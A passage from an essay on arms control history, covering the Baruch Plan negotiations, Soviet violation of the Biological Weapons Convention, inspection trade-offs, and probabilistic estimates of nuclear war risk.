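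In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway traces that change through cables from Stalin's personal archive. On 12 October Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that the delegation's "passive defense" made it look opposed to any verification. Later that month Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. On 7 November Molotov cabled him that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for omitting control, and suggested adding permanent control under the Security Council, with special inspection bodies. Stalin agreed two days later, asking only that the control of atomic energy be separate from the control of arms reductions, which would be temporary.

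The cables are good evidence that Stalin followed the talks closely and would give ground in public when his position looked weak, but they do little to show that he wanted an agreement. Holloway thinks Stalin meant to deny the United States any political gain from its atomic monopoly, and that he needed a coherent alternative to do so.

Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up making his own bomb. He added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". This weakens the claim, because it leaves open what Stalin would have done if Truman had been willing to give them up.

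### What went wrong in Washington

American support for international control was fading before the talks began. In February 1946 newspapers reported that Soviet spies had tried to obtain atomic secrets in Canada and the United States. The Canadian case began with Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk who had defected from the Soviet embassy in Ottawa the previous September. Public support fell, and even some scientists drew back when they heard rumours of a congressional investigation at Oak Ridge. Zaidi and Dafoe think that General Leslie Groves, the wartime head of the bomb project, may have leaked the spy story, though it may have been someone at the FBI or the Justice Department.

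Two events that summer gave Moscow further reason to doubt the American offer. On 1 July, less than three weeks after Baruch's speech, the United States exploded an atomic bomb over a fleet of target ships at Bikini Atoll, and later that month it exploded another underwater. Rivalry between the American armed services was a major reason for the tests, but they also showed that the country was still developing the weapon it was offering to give up. In August Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, often called the McMahon Act, which cut off atomic cooperation even with Britain. Goldschmidt argues that the Act pushed other countries towards programmes of their own. In January 1947 the British government secretly decided to make a bomb.

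The fight over the Act also distracted the scientists who had campaigned hardest for international control. In 1946 they spent far more effort on keeping atomic energy out of military hands at home than on examining the American plan for international control.

Truman had appointed Baruch largely because conservatives in Congress would accept him, and soon regretted it. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants' plan, and he chose advisers who knew little about atomic matters. Dean Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought his attack on the veto was pointless, since the other countries could act against a violator, or go to war, without the Security Council. But Baruch had stressed the issue so heavily in public that he had little room to compromise on it.

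Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, made the same criticism and a more serious one about the order of events. Baruch wanted to start with a survey of Soviet resources. Wallace pointed out that the Soviets' only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of their ore and of their scientific progress, and that the Americans wanted to learn about both before deciding whether to proceed. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, asked why the Americans should be able to go on making bombs for most of the transition.

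Secrecy made the American side overconfident. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of the country's wartime science, advised that others could catch up within four years. Groves usually said twenty. He relied partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's rich uranium ore, which he could not discuss with his critics. Secrecy rules also kept Bush and Conant from making their case. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb less than five years after their warning.

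Military planners knew little more. One war plan of January 1946 called for 196 atomic bombs, but at the end of that year the United States had about seven. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 to learn how few there were. Officials who believed they had a twenty-year lead saw little reason to bargain it away. The public was confused too. In September 1945 about 70 per cent of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, though 90 per cent thought the country could not keep it for long.

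The scientists' forecasts were better than Groves's, but they were not involved when Truman chose Baruch. Truman called Oppenheimer a "cry-baby scientist" after a meeting in October 1945 and kept him at a distance. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that experts may do more good by finding political allies and shaping the debate than by doing slightly more technical work. They describe American policy as muddling through, driven by egos, committee fights and short-term aims. James Byrnes, for example, had set up the Acheson committee partly to keep atomic diplomacy in the State Department and away from Congress.

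It is harder to judge how much Washington still wanted a deal by the end of 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe think the administration had given up hope by the middle of the year and was negotiating only for propaganda. But Dekanozov (1946), writing from the Soviet foreign ministry in *Cable No. 641, Dekanozov to Cde. Stalin*, reported that Ambassador Smith asked that November to see Stalin about atomic control and said that Truman attached great importance to it. An ambassador might have said that whether or not Washington still wanted a deal. Stronger evidence comes from a US government history published by OSTI, the Energy Department's information office, which reports that American officials disagreed about the veto but never considered concessions on the international authority or on the stages.

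### The Soviet offer of June 1947

On 11 June 1947, more than five months after the vote on Baruch's plan, Gromyko presented a much fuller scheme. Governments would keep their own mines and plants, and an International Control Commission would inspect them periodically. Its inspectors could enter any such site, weigh and analyse materials, check the accounts and carry out special investigations if they suspected a violation. The commission could recommend penalties to the Security Council, where the veto would still apply.

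Goldschmidt helped to reject the Soviet plan but later decided that it had been very like the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Both leave nuclear plants under national control, rely on periodic inspection and protect peaceful research. The Soviet plan was stricter because it covered uranium mines, which inspectors under the treaty do not visit, and applied to the Soviet Union itself. The day after Gromyko presented it, Goldschmidt wrote to colleagues in Paris that the chance of a general agreement had risen from one in ten thousand to perhaps one in fifty.

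The problem with the Soviet plan was its timetable, under which a ban on atomic weapons would come into force before governments concluded the agreement on inspection. The United States would therefore have had to scrap its bombs before anyone could visit a Soviet plant. The commission rejected the plan by nine votes to two on 5 April 1948. Experts from four delegations, including Goldschmidt, had called it "completely unrealistic" to expect any nation to renounce atomic weapons without assurance about the others. Goldschmidt later noted ruefully that by 1986, 127 countries without nuclear weapons had done that by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The comparison makes the Soviet plan look more reasonable than it was. Those countries gave up weapons they did not have, and several had a nuclear ally to protect them, whereas Moscow was asking the only nuclear power to disarm first.

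Goldschmidt regrets that talks on inspection were not well advanced when the Soviet Union tested its bomb in 1949. He thinks they might then have led to a treaty that kept the number of nuclear powers at two, each with a small stock, before anyone had a hydrogen bomb. He does not believe that either superpower would have renounced the bomb in 1948.

But he also admits that Moscow may have made the offer because its own condition ensured that it would be refused. The first Soviet reactor had started up in December 1946, and inspectors would have found a weapons programme well under way. If his proposal had been accepted, Stalin would have had to stop that programme or hide it. His government did not relax the condition. In a draft directive of November 1948, in the collection Holloway describes, it told Soviet delegates that quotas on atomic production were useless without a ban on the weapons.

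### Stalin, Baruch or both

Gromyko and Ambassador Smith came close to saying that Stalin would have refused any plan that stopped him from getting a bomb, and Stalin's orders to Kurchatov support that view. But nobody tested it, because the United States never offered to begin the process by stopping its own bomb production.

Wallace was the most prominent official at the time to blame the American terms. Those terms hurt the chances of agreement, especially the demand that Moscow reveal its resources first. But even without the clause on the veto, an international body would have owned the most important Soviet atomic plants. That idea came from the consultants, not from Baruch, and Gromyko called it "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" in 1947. Wallace's criticism shows that the offer was lopsided, but not that Stalin would have accepted a fairer one.

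Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the proposals failed for several reasons, and that removing any one of them would not have been enough. Stalin wanted a bomb, the Americans relied on theirs to offset the large Soviet army in Europe, and the two governments were already quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran. They also needed a sequence of steps that left neither side vulnerable, and inspections that both could accept.

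Suppose an agreement needed four things: a Soviet leader willing to stop, an American government willing to disarm, a safe order of steps and tolerable inspections. If each had an independent one-in-five chance, the chance of getting all four would be one in 625. A perfect American timetable, which would guarantee a safe order of steps, would raise that only to one in 125. These numbers are invented, and the real chance was probably better because the conditions were linked. A less hostile Stalin would have made Washington more willing to disarm. Even so, agreement was so unlikely to begin with that Baruch could have made it several times less likely without making the world much worse off. This explanation fits the evidence better than blaming either Stalin or Baruch alone.

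### What someone could have changed

| What would have had to differ | Who could have changed it | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| The demand to drop the veto | Truman | Small, since ownership and inspection still divided the two sides |
| American bomb-making during the transition | Truman, against military opposition | Answers *Pravda*'s complaint, but weakens the defence of Western Europe |
| Groves's estimate of twenty years | Truman, by giving the scientists a hearing | Could favour control or a preventive attack |
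| Soviet secrecy | Stalin | Large, but at a cost he thought dangerous |
| The quarrel over Europe and Asia | Both governments, over years | Large |
| Stalin's rule | Nobody in Washington | Unknown |

The Soviet Union had a military reason for secrecy, beyond Stalin's suspicious character. To satisfy Washington that no plant was hidden, inspectors would have had to learn where the Soviet plants were, and American bomber crews needed the same information. American planners in the late 1940s had great difficulty choosing targets because they lacked it. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any scheme that would have given the United States enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's survival. When Moscow did admit inspectors to its missile bases in the 1980s, it also had submarines at sea, which a list of base locations would not have helped an enemy destroy.

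Better American intelligence might not have helped. If officials had known how soon the Soviet Union would have a bomb, some would have pressed harder for control and others for war. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States threaten to use atomic bombs on Soviet nuclear plants unless Moscow accepted the Baruch plan. This was not a realistic way to get an agreement. The United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947, and the Soviet army could probably have occupied much of Europe in response.

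Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better-informed or better-organised policymaking would have been enough, so they consider much larger changes. They cite one historian's speculation that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. Rough equality between the superpowers might also have made it easier to find a fair bargain.

Western leaders probably had their best opportunity before Hiroshima. Roosevelt and Churchill rejected Niels Bohr's appeal for openness on 19 September 1944. Ten days later Kurchatov wrote to Lavrentii Beria, the secret police chief in charge of the Soviet project, that work on uranium remained "completely unsatisfactory" and begged for more support. Stalin had not yet committed himself to a crash programme, and the three countries were still allies. Stalin might well have refused an offer, and an announcement would have told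 him little because his spies had already told him about the American project. But Roosevelt would have given up less by making an offer then than Truman did two years later.

Soviet sources do not yet show what Stalin would have accepted at any of these moments. Holloway wrote in the Cold War International History Project's bulletin in 1994 that the Presidential Archive, which held crucial papers on nuclear policy, was still closed to foreign researchers. He also warned readers to treat Gromyko's memoirs with caution. Most of the cables he has since presented come from the last three months of 1946. They cannot settle why Moscow offered detailed inspections in June 1947, or whether Stalin ever discussed terms on which he would stop his own programme. Goldschmidt, who took part in the negotiations, could only guess what the Politburo had expected from its offer.

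## Whether a ban holds without inspection

In 1972, the governments that had failed to agree on atomic inspectors in the 1940s agreed to ban biological weapons without any inspectors. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention but violated it from the day it came into force in 1975 until at least 1992.

### Biopreparat and its products

The Soviet Union had worked on germ weapons since 1928. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg 2014) reports that the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of this work at the end of 1971, a little over three months before Moscow signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Soviet and American scientists had previously looked for tougher or deadlier germs by growing many and selecting the best. The new programme used genetic engineering to make germs that could resist antibiotics, get past vaccines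 or escape detection.

The Soviet biological weapons programme used some 40 to 50 sites. The ministries of defence, agriculture and health ran some of them, and Biopreparat, a new and supposedly civilian organisation, ran others. In his memoir *Biohazard*, Ken Alibek, who worked at Biopreparat, called it the hub of "a clandestine empire". At least seven or eight factories were ready to make thousands of tons of germs within a year if Soviet leaders expected a major war with the United States. By comparison, the American inventory of 1970 included 100 kilograms of anthrax.

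The finished weapons were less advanced than the research. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them, but its stockpile still contained no genetically modified strains. Medium bombers would have sprayed the germs or dropped them in bomblets, and could not have reached any American state except Alaska. Leitenberg found no evidence for reports that the Soviet Union had put germs on intercontinental missiles. The likely targets were therefore Europe and China. Research continued on more ambitious weapons, and defectors cited in Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* described work on drug-resistant plague and on substances that could alter moods, heart rhythms and sleep.

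### Why Moscow cheated

The Soviet documents on the decision are still secret. Most of what outsiders know comes from Biopreparat's managers, who were too junior to learn why the leadership wanted the programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) considers the threats Soviet leaders thought they faced, how the military acquired weapons, and the poor state of Soviet biology. Soviet biologists had fallen behind the West and, in Zilinskas's phrase, had reason to "play the military card" to bring genetic engineering into the country's laboratories.

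Soviet leaders may also have believed that the United States was cheating. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Moscow false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, they used a double agent to claim that offensive work was continuing in secret. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

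According to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who wrote a history of the programme together, suggested that Soviet officials increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly believed the Americans were doing the same. Two years later Leitenberg concluded that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the Convention on a massive scale. Both claims can be true, since the deception could have increased the output of one weapon in a programme that would have existed anyway.

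Leitenberg points out that the Central Committee papers he obtained never mention the deception, but the omission is weak evidence because the papers date from 1986 onwards, long after the decision. His interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists are better evidence, because they had an obvious motive to blame the Americans and apparently did not. Still, the deception was foolish whatever its effect, because Meselson had hoped that American restraint would discourage other countries from imitating the United States, and American agents were telling the Soviet Union, the most important of those countries, that there was no restraint.

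### The map of Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979 an anthrax epidemic killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American agencies suspected that spores had escaped from Compound 19, a military microbiology laboratory in the city. In 1988 two Soviet doctors who had dealt with the outbreak came to the United States to defend the official explanation. Meselson and three of his later co-authors heard them and found it plausible, but wanted more evidence.

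Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues could not investigate the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk until June 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The KGB had taken the hospital records, so for *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) they had to reconstruct the list of victims from gravestones, notes on 42 autopsies, a government list of 68 dead drawn up to compensate families, and interviews with relatives and survivors about where each patient had lived and worked.

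They then mapped where 66 patients had probably been during the day in the week of 2 April. Sixty of them were in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

Five army reservists among the patients helped to establish the date of the release. They neither lived nor regularly worked in the strip, but they had attended classes at an army base next to Compound 19, starting on the morning of Monday 2 April. Weather records from the local airport showed that between then and 4 April, when the first recorded patient fell ill, the wind blew along the strip only on the Monday. During the rest of April it blew that way in fewer than 2 per cent of readings. Contaminated meat could not explain why the victims' locations lined up with the wind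 on that one day.

Russian sceptics had argued that a leak would have infected far more people close to the laboratory than farther away. Meselson and colleagues answered that the cloud had widened as it drifted, so it became thinner but passed over more people. They calculated that between 300 metres and three kilometres from the source, the dose at the centre of the cloud fell by a factor of 40, but the total dose across its width fell only by a factor of four.

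Meselson's team estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores had escaped. The release did not by itself prove a violation of the Convention, which allows a laboratory to keep anthrax for developing a vaccine. Officials at Compound 19 said they had been doing that. The map showed where the spores came from, but the team acknowledged that it did not show what work the laboratory was doing or what had caused the release. Outsiders had needed thirteen years and the fall of the government to establish even the source.

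### Defectors and closed laboratories

People who had worked in the programme provided better evidence of its purpose. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its main research institutes, defected to Britain. The following March, Britain and the United States asked Moscow to end the programme. Their leaders and diplomats raised the matter with Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991.

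Politburo papers show that Gorbachev knew about the Soviet biological weapons programme, although he repeatedly denied that it existed. The leadership debated how to hide it, according to History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010). The same government had recently let American inspectors watch it destroy missiles, but those missiles had been legal until the INF Treaty banned them, whereas opening a germ factory would have meant admitting to fifteen years of violations. Gorbachev was also losing control of the country, and military officials habitually lied to him, according to Leitenberg.

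Under American pressure, Boris Yeltsin admitted to the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1992 and promised to abolish it, but he kept the officers who had run it in their posts. That September, Russia, the United States and Britain signed the Trilateral Statement, in which Russia agreed to give access to its military biological sites. Russian negotiators then stalled over the details until the talks ended in 1996.

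Offers of money did more than diplomatic pressure. American and European programmes helped convert the Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites to civilian work, which let outsiders see what went on there. Almost nothing from the Soviet programme seems to have spread to other countries. But the defence ministry's three main laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014, and nobody outside Russia could say whether their offensive work had stopped. Zilinskas reports that under Vladimir Putin, senior officials again claimed that the Soviet programme had been purely defensive.

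### The protocol of 2001 and the talks of 2026

In the 1990s the Convention's members began negotiating a protocol to add the inspections it lacked. The 2001 draft would have required governments to declare their most important biological sites, accept some visits and allow an investigation if another member accused them of cheating. In July 2001 the United States said it could not support the draft even with changes. The talks required consensus, so this ended them, although governments were also still arguing over export controls.

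American officials thought visits would seldom catch a cheater, because a vaccine plant and a weapons plant use much the same equipment. The visits could also expose drug companies' trade secrets and American research on defences against germs.

Iraq's history supports their doubts about catching cheaters. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors in Iraq had far more power than the protocol would have granted. Yet *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) reports that Iraq concealed most of its biological programme for years, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law happened to defect. But the Soviet programme was much larger, and Moscow would have found it harder to explain seven or eight idle factories to inspectors than to leave them off a form that nobody checked.

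The deadlock lasted 21 years, until members set up a working group in 2022 to strengthen the Convention. The group's ninth session ended on 21 August 2026, by which time delegates had agreed or nearly agreed on 93.5 per cent of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December in Geneva. Delegates still disagree about whether governments may restrict exports of biological materials and equipment that could help someone make a weapon, as Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) explains.

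The Italian ambassador, Leonardo Bencini, who chaired the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Even with an agreement, the report would not by itself create any inspections, because much of the draft's language on verification concerns what later discussions might cover. The report goes next to a conference of all the members in 2027.

### Three inspections or seven

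Nuclear negotiators faced a similar problem in the test-ban talks of 1963. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so someone would sometimes have to visit the site of a suspicious tremor. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. Daley, who recommends the episode to anyone designing limits on AI training, points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could tolerate, rather than the result of technical calculations.

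Suppose that seismographs record 100 unexplained tremors in a year, that ten of them are secret tests, and that inspectors choose sites at random and always recognise a test when they visit one. Three inspections would give them a 27 per cent chance of finding at least one test, and seven would give them a 53 per cent chance. They would do better if they could pick out the most suspicious tremors, but a government that needed only one test would be much harder to catch. So the difference between three and seven inspections mattered, but even with seven, a government could have cheated with a good chance of not being caught.

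The two governments also disagreed about how the inspections would work, and Moscow feared that inspectors would spy. The treaty they signed that August left out underground tests, the only kind that seemed to need inspections.

### What inspectors learn besides compliance

Coe and Vaynman think this conflict between proof and secrecy is the main reason arms control is rare. Two rivals could often save money by agreeing not to build weapons. Each could prove its compliance by letting the other inspect, so fear of cheating does not fully explain why they seldom agree. But an inspector who visits a base to search for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

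Their model sets a minimum level of inspection. In a simplified form, a government that cheats has a chance a of finishing its weapon in a given period. If it has not finished, inspectors have a chance t of catching it. The government loses R, the benefit of the agreement, if it is caught or if it finishes the weapon, because the weapon then becomes known. Having the weapon is worth G, and trying to build it costs k. The government will comply if

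(a + t(1 − a)) × R ≥ a × G − k

Let R be 10, G be 50 and k be 1. If the chance of finishing the weapon is 10 per cent, inspectors need at least a one-in-three chance of catching the attempt, and if it rises to 20 per cent, they need a chance of nearly nine in ten. Weapons that are quick to build therefore require much closer inspection.

Inspections can also reveal too much. The inspecting side may then gain more by using what it has learned, in an attack or an arms race, than by keeping the agreement. If proving compliance requires more inspection than is safe, no agreement can satisfy both sides.

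Coe and Vaynman find examples from well before the nuclear age. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s could limit large warships without inspections because the ships took years to build and foreign spies could see them under construction. Talks on limiting armies and air forces failed because those limits would have needed inspections, which Britain feared would expose how weak its forces were, or what its navy minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

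In Iraq, inspections risked revealing how to reach Saddam himself. To be sure that he had no banned weapons, inspectors needed to search his palaces and question the office that handled his personal security, while the United States was helping people who wanted to overthrow him. He obstructed the inspectors, and American officials took this as a sign that he was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that the 2003 war would not have happened without this conflict between inspections and Saddam's security. That is too confident, since it assumes that Washington would have believed the inspectors and had no other reason to invade. But their explanation of why Saddam obstructed inspections after giving up his weapons is convincing.

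| Agreement | What it limited | Difficulty of hiding it | Main means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaties, 1922 and 1930 | Large warships | High | Spies and newspapers |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Tests in the air, in space and under water | High | Sensors outside the other country |
| SALT I, 1972 | Missile launchers | High for fixed silos | Satellites |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Mobile intermediate-range missiles | Moderate | Inspectors |
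| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Germs and toxins for hostile use | Low | None agreed |

Satellite photographs helped because they let each side count the other's silos without entering its bases. A proposed freeze on missiles had failed in 1964, before the photographs were good enough to check it. The INF Treaty covered missiles small enough to be moved at night without satellites detecting them. American negotiators first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised they could not accept Soviet inspections of American weapons plants on those terms. They settled for narrower access, including a sensor at a Soviet factory that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of the legal ones.

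Nobody has a similar sensor for a germ weapon, because the banned item and the legal one may be the same microbe. Inspectors would have to read laboratory notebooks and question staff, which would also expose commercial and military secrets. Coe and Vaynman's reasoning explains the American refusal in 2001 well but the Convention itself less well, since a ban that nobody can check should not attract governments that fear cheating. The United States could join without that fear because it had already given up the weapon.

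### What the ban achieved

The largest biological weapons programme in history, the Soviet Union's, grew while the Convention was in force. An anthrax leak from a military facility in Sverdlovsk killed civilians in 1979, and the Convention gave nobody the right to go there and investigate. The Convention may also have made the programme easier to hide, because Soviet diplomats could answer any accusation by pointing to their country's signature.

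Defenders of the ban on biological weapons can say that the Soviet programme was decades old and began expanding before Moscow signed, so it would probably have gone ahead without a treaty. Without the ban, other governments could also have built these weapons openly and legally. The ban forced Moscow to keep its programme secret. When a defector exposed it, Britain and the United States could demand that Moscow keep its promise, and Yeltsin felt obliged to say he would keep it.

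The defenders have the better case that the ban was worth having. The United States gave up almost nothing, and other governments had a reason not to start programmes of their own. It is harder to say how many would have done so without the ban, or whether the treaty helped prevent the use of the Soviet weapons. The critics are right that it gave little protection against a government determined to cheat, and Moscow had decided to break it before signing. Inspectors would probably have made the Soviet programme smaller and more expensive, even if they could not have stopped it. That would have mattered most to countries such as West Germany, which was within range of Soviet bombers and had no nuclear weapons of its own, so it relied on the treaty and its alliance with the United States.

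## Whether design and luck can be told apart

For years the Soviet Union could have attacked West Germany with biological weapons, but it never did. Perhaps something restrained it, or perhaps the occasion never arose. The same uncertainty applies to nuclear weapons, and several researchers have tried to reduce it by estimating the annual risk of nuclear war. Humanity needed little luck to survive the Cold War if that risk was 0.1 per cent, but a good deal if it was 2 per cent.

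Governments relied on deterrence for decades without such an estimate. Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford University, complained in 2008 that people rejected any change in nuclear policy as too risky because deterrence had kept the peace for 63 years. He had searched the literature and asked specialists but found no study of how often deterrence might fail, so nobody knew whether the alternatives were riskier. RAND, an American research organisation, later found that the United States did not seem to have a consistent method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war, which starts when a government misreads a warning or an enemy's actions.

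### What eighty years without nuclear war can show

The simplest method uses only the number of years since 1945. Laplace's rule, from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, gives the chance that something which has not happened in n trials will happen in the next one:

1 / (n + 2)

After 80 years without nuclear war, the rule gives a chance of 1/82, or about 1.2 per cent, for the next year. But it assumes that every level of annual risk from 0 to 100 per cent was equally likely at the start. With n = 0 it therefore gives an even chance of nuclear war in the first year, which hardly anyone would have believed in 1946. Another standard starting assumption gives more weight to risks near 0 and 100 per cent. With the same evidence, it changes the formula to 1/(2n + 2) and the answer to 0.6 per cent.

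The record of 80 years without nuclear war is better at ruling out high risks than low ones. If the risk were 3.7 per cent a year, the chance of such a record would be only 5 per cent, so 3.7 per cent is the 95 per cent upper bound. There is no lower bound above zero, because the record is also consistent with zero risk.

These calculations treat every year as an equally good test of deterrence, but some years tested it much harder than others. In a later chapter, Hellman judged that the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably accounted for more than 10 per cent of the total risk in the 66 years from 1955, although it made up only 0.13 per cent of that time. If he is right, many of the quiet years are weak evidence of what would happen in another crisis.

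Bayes's rule shows how far the record should change someone's mind. Suppose the world is either safe, with an annual risk of 0.1 per cent, or dangerous, with an annual risk of 2 per cent, and someone begins by thinking the two equally likely. The chance of 80 years without nuclear war is 0.999^80, or about 0.92, in the safe world and 0.98^80, or about 0.20, in the dangerous one. The probability that the world is safe therefore rises from 50 per cent to

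0.92 / (0.92 + 0.20) ≈ 82 per cent

The remaining 18 per cent chance that the world is the dangerous one still accounts for about four-fifths of the risk for the next year, which is 0.44 per cent averaged over both possibilities. The result also depends on the starting odds. Someone who began 90 per cent sure that the world was dangerous would still be 66 per cent sure after 80 years of peace.

### What near misses add

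A near miss can lower the probability that the world is the safe one. Suppose a crisis as grave as the Cuban missile crisis is five times as likely in the dangerous world as in the safe one. Learning of one such crisis would divide the odds in favour of the safe world by five, lowering its probability from 82 to 48 per cent and cancelling the reassurance from eighty years without nuclear war.

The factor of five is invented, and the right figure depends on how the incident ended. Even good warning equipment breaks down. An alarm that officers dismissed by checking other sensors, as in November 1979, is therefore nearly as likely in a safe world as in a dangerous one, so it should hardly change anyone's estimate of the danger. A bomb that failed to explode only because its fall happened to break a contact is much more likely in a world with poor safeguards. Historians also search for frightening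 incidents, and some, such as Able Archer, turn out to have been less dangerous than people thought.

Simply counting near misses adds very little. A commission convened by The Lancet counted 21 close calls with nuclear weapons from 1948 to 2010, according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*. Since none of them led to war, the upper bound on the chance that a close call does so is about 13 per cent. At one close call every three years, that comes to 4.4 per cent a year. Ignoring the close calls and using only the 63 years without war gives an upper bound of 4.6 per cent a year. The two figures are almost identical because both rest on the fact that no war happened. Learning more requires judging how close each incident came to war.

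### Estimates built from chains of events

A fault tree is a diagram of how smaller failures could combine to cause a disaster. Engineers use fault trees to estimate the frequency of disasters too rare to count. They estimate how often each chain of failures begins and the chance of each further step, then multiply these numbers.

In *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence*, Hellman examined one route to war, a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis. He estimated that events that could start such a crisis occur at a rate of 6 per cent a year, that a third of them grow into a major crisis, and that a major crisis has a 10 to 50 per cent chance of leading to the use of a nuclear weapon. These figures give an annual risk of nuclear use between 0.2 and 1 per cent. Full-scale war is less likely, because the fighting might stop after the first weapon. In an article published by the Federation of American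 Scientists, Hellman calculated that one report's criterion for acceptable risk would allow full-scale war a probability of only about 0.0005 per cent a year. He put the actual risk at least 100 and possibly 1,000 times higher, which is 0.05 to 0.5 per cent a year.

The chance that a major crisis leads to nuclear use is the weakest part of the calculation. Hellman based his estimate on the events of 1962 and what the participants said afterwards. President Kennedy guessed that the chance of nuclear war was one in three, according to *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn, 2026). Hellman (2022) put the risk of full-scale war in such a crisis at more than 10 per cent, and thought humanity was unlikely to survive ten of them. At exactly 10 per cent each, the chance of surviving ten would be 35 per cent. On Kennedy's figure, it would be less than 2 per cent. We can't tell which figure is better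 from how the crisis ended, because a peaceful ending was the most likely result under both.

False alarms are more common than crises, so they provide more data. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) modelled how the United States or Russia might launch missiles after mistaking a false alarm for an attack. According to a summary published by IEET, their fault tree begins with events such as a research rocket, a faulty chip or wild animal activity, and follows the decisions that officers and leaders would then make. The model treats the alarms as a Poisson process, in which events arrive at random but at a steady average rate. If false alarms lead to an average of λ launches a year, the chance of at least one launch in a year is 1 − e^(−λ), or about λ when λ is small.

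Barrett and colleagues used different figures for times of low and high tension. Suppose there are two serious alarms a year, and each has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a launch in calm times and a one-in-100 chance in a crisis. If crises take up 1 per cent of the time, they account for about ten times as much risk as the other 99 per cent. A safeguard that works only when relations are good would then do little to reduce the total risk.

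The median estimate for inadvertent war between the United States and Russia was about 0.9 per cent a year, with a 90 per cent range from 0.02 to 7 per cent. Barrett and colleagues' *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) explains that little information on the frequency of alarms is public, and assumes that warning systems and procedures had been much the same for 37 years. At 7 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding such a war for 37 years would have been about 7 per cent. The years of peace therefore make the highest estimates unlikely, but they cannot show whether the annual risk was closer to 0.02 or 0.9 per cent.

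Over eighteen months in 1979 and 1980, the United States held 147 threat conferences, of which four, or about one in 37, reached the next level. If one in 37 also passed each later step, an alarm would reach the president about once in 14 years and lead him to launch about once in 500 years, an annual risk of 0.2 per cent. This estimate is uncertain because only four incidents tested the next step. None went further, which would not be surprising even if half of all such incidents normally reached the president. The calculation also assumes that each check fails independently of the others, which was not the case at Goldsboro.

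### What experts estimate

When there are too few cases to estimate a risk from, researchers can ask experts. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) ran the largest such survey, reported in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* They asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median participant spent nine hours on two questionnaires and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation. The median answer was 5 per cent among experts, 1 per cent among superforecasters and 10 per cent among a sample of the American public.

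Williams and colleagues compared their results with earlier surveys, some of which appear below. The annual figures for 2024 are calculated as if the risk were the same in every year to 2045.

| Year | Who answered | Event | Median | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 11 nuclear experts | Use in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.7% |
| 2005 | 79 security experts | Nuclear attack within ten years | 20% | 2.2% |
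| 2022 | 12 experts on catastrophic risks | Nuclear weapons kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 8% | 0.11% |
| 2022 | 88 superforecasters | The same | 4% | 0.05% |
| 2024 | 110 nuclear experts | At least 10 million deaths before 2045 | 5% | 0.25% |
| 2024 | 41 superforecasters | The same | 1% | 0.05% |

Much of the variation comes from differences in the questions, since the use of a single bomb is more likely than the death of a tenth of humanity. But in 2022 and 2024 the experts gave higher figures than the superforecasters for the same event. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions whose answers were soon known, and nobody knows how well that skill carries over to something that has not happened since 1945. The experts know more about the weapons, but people who fear nuclear war may also be more likely to choose a career studying it.

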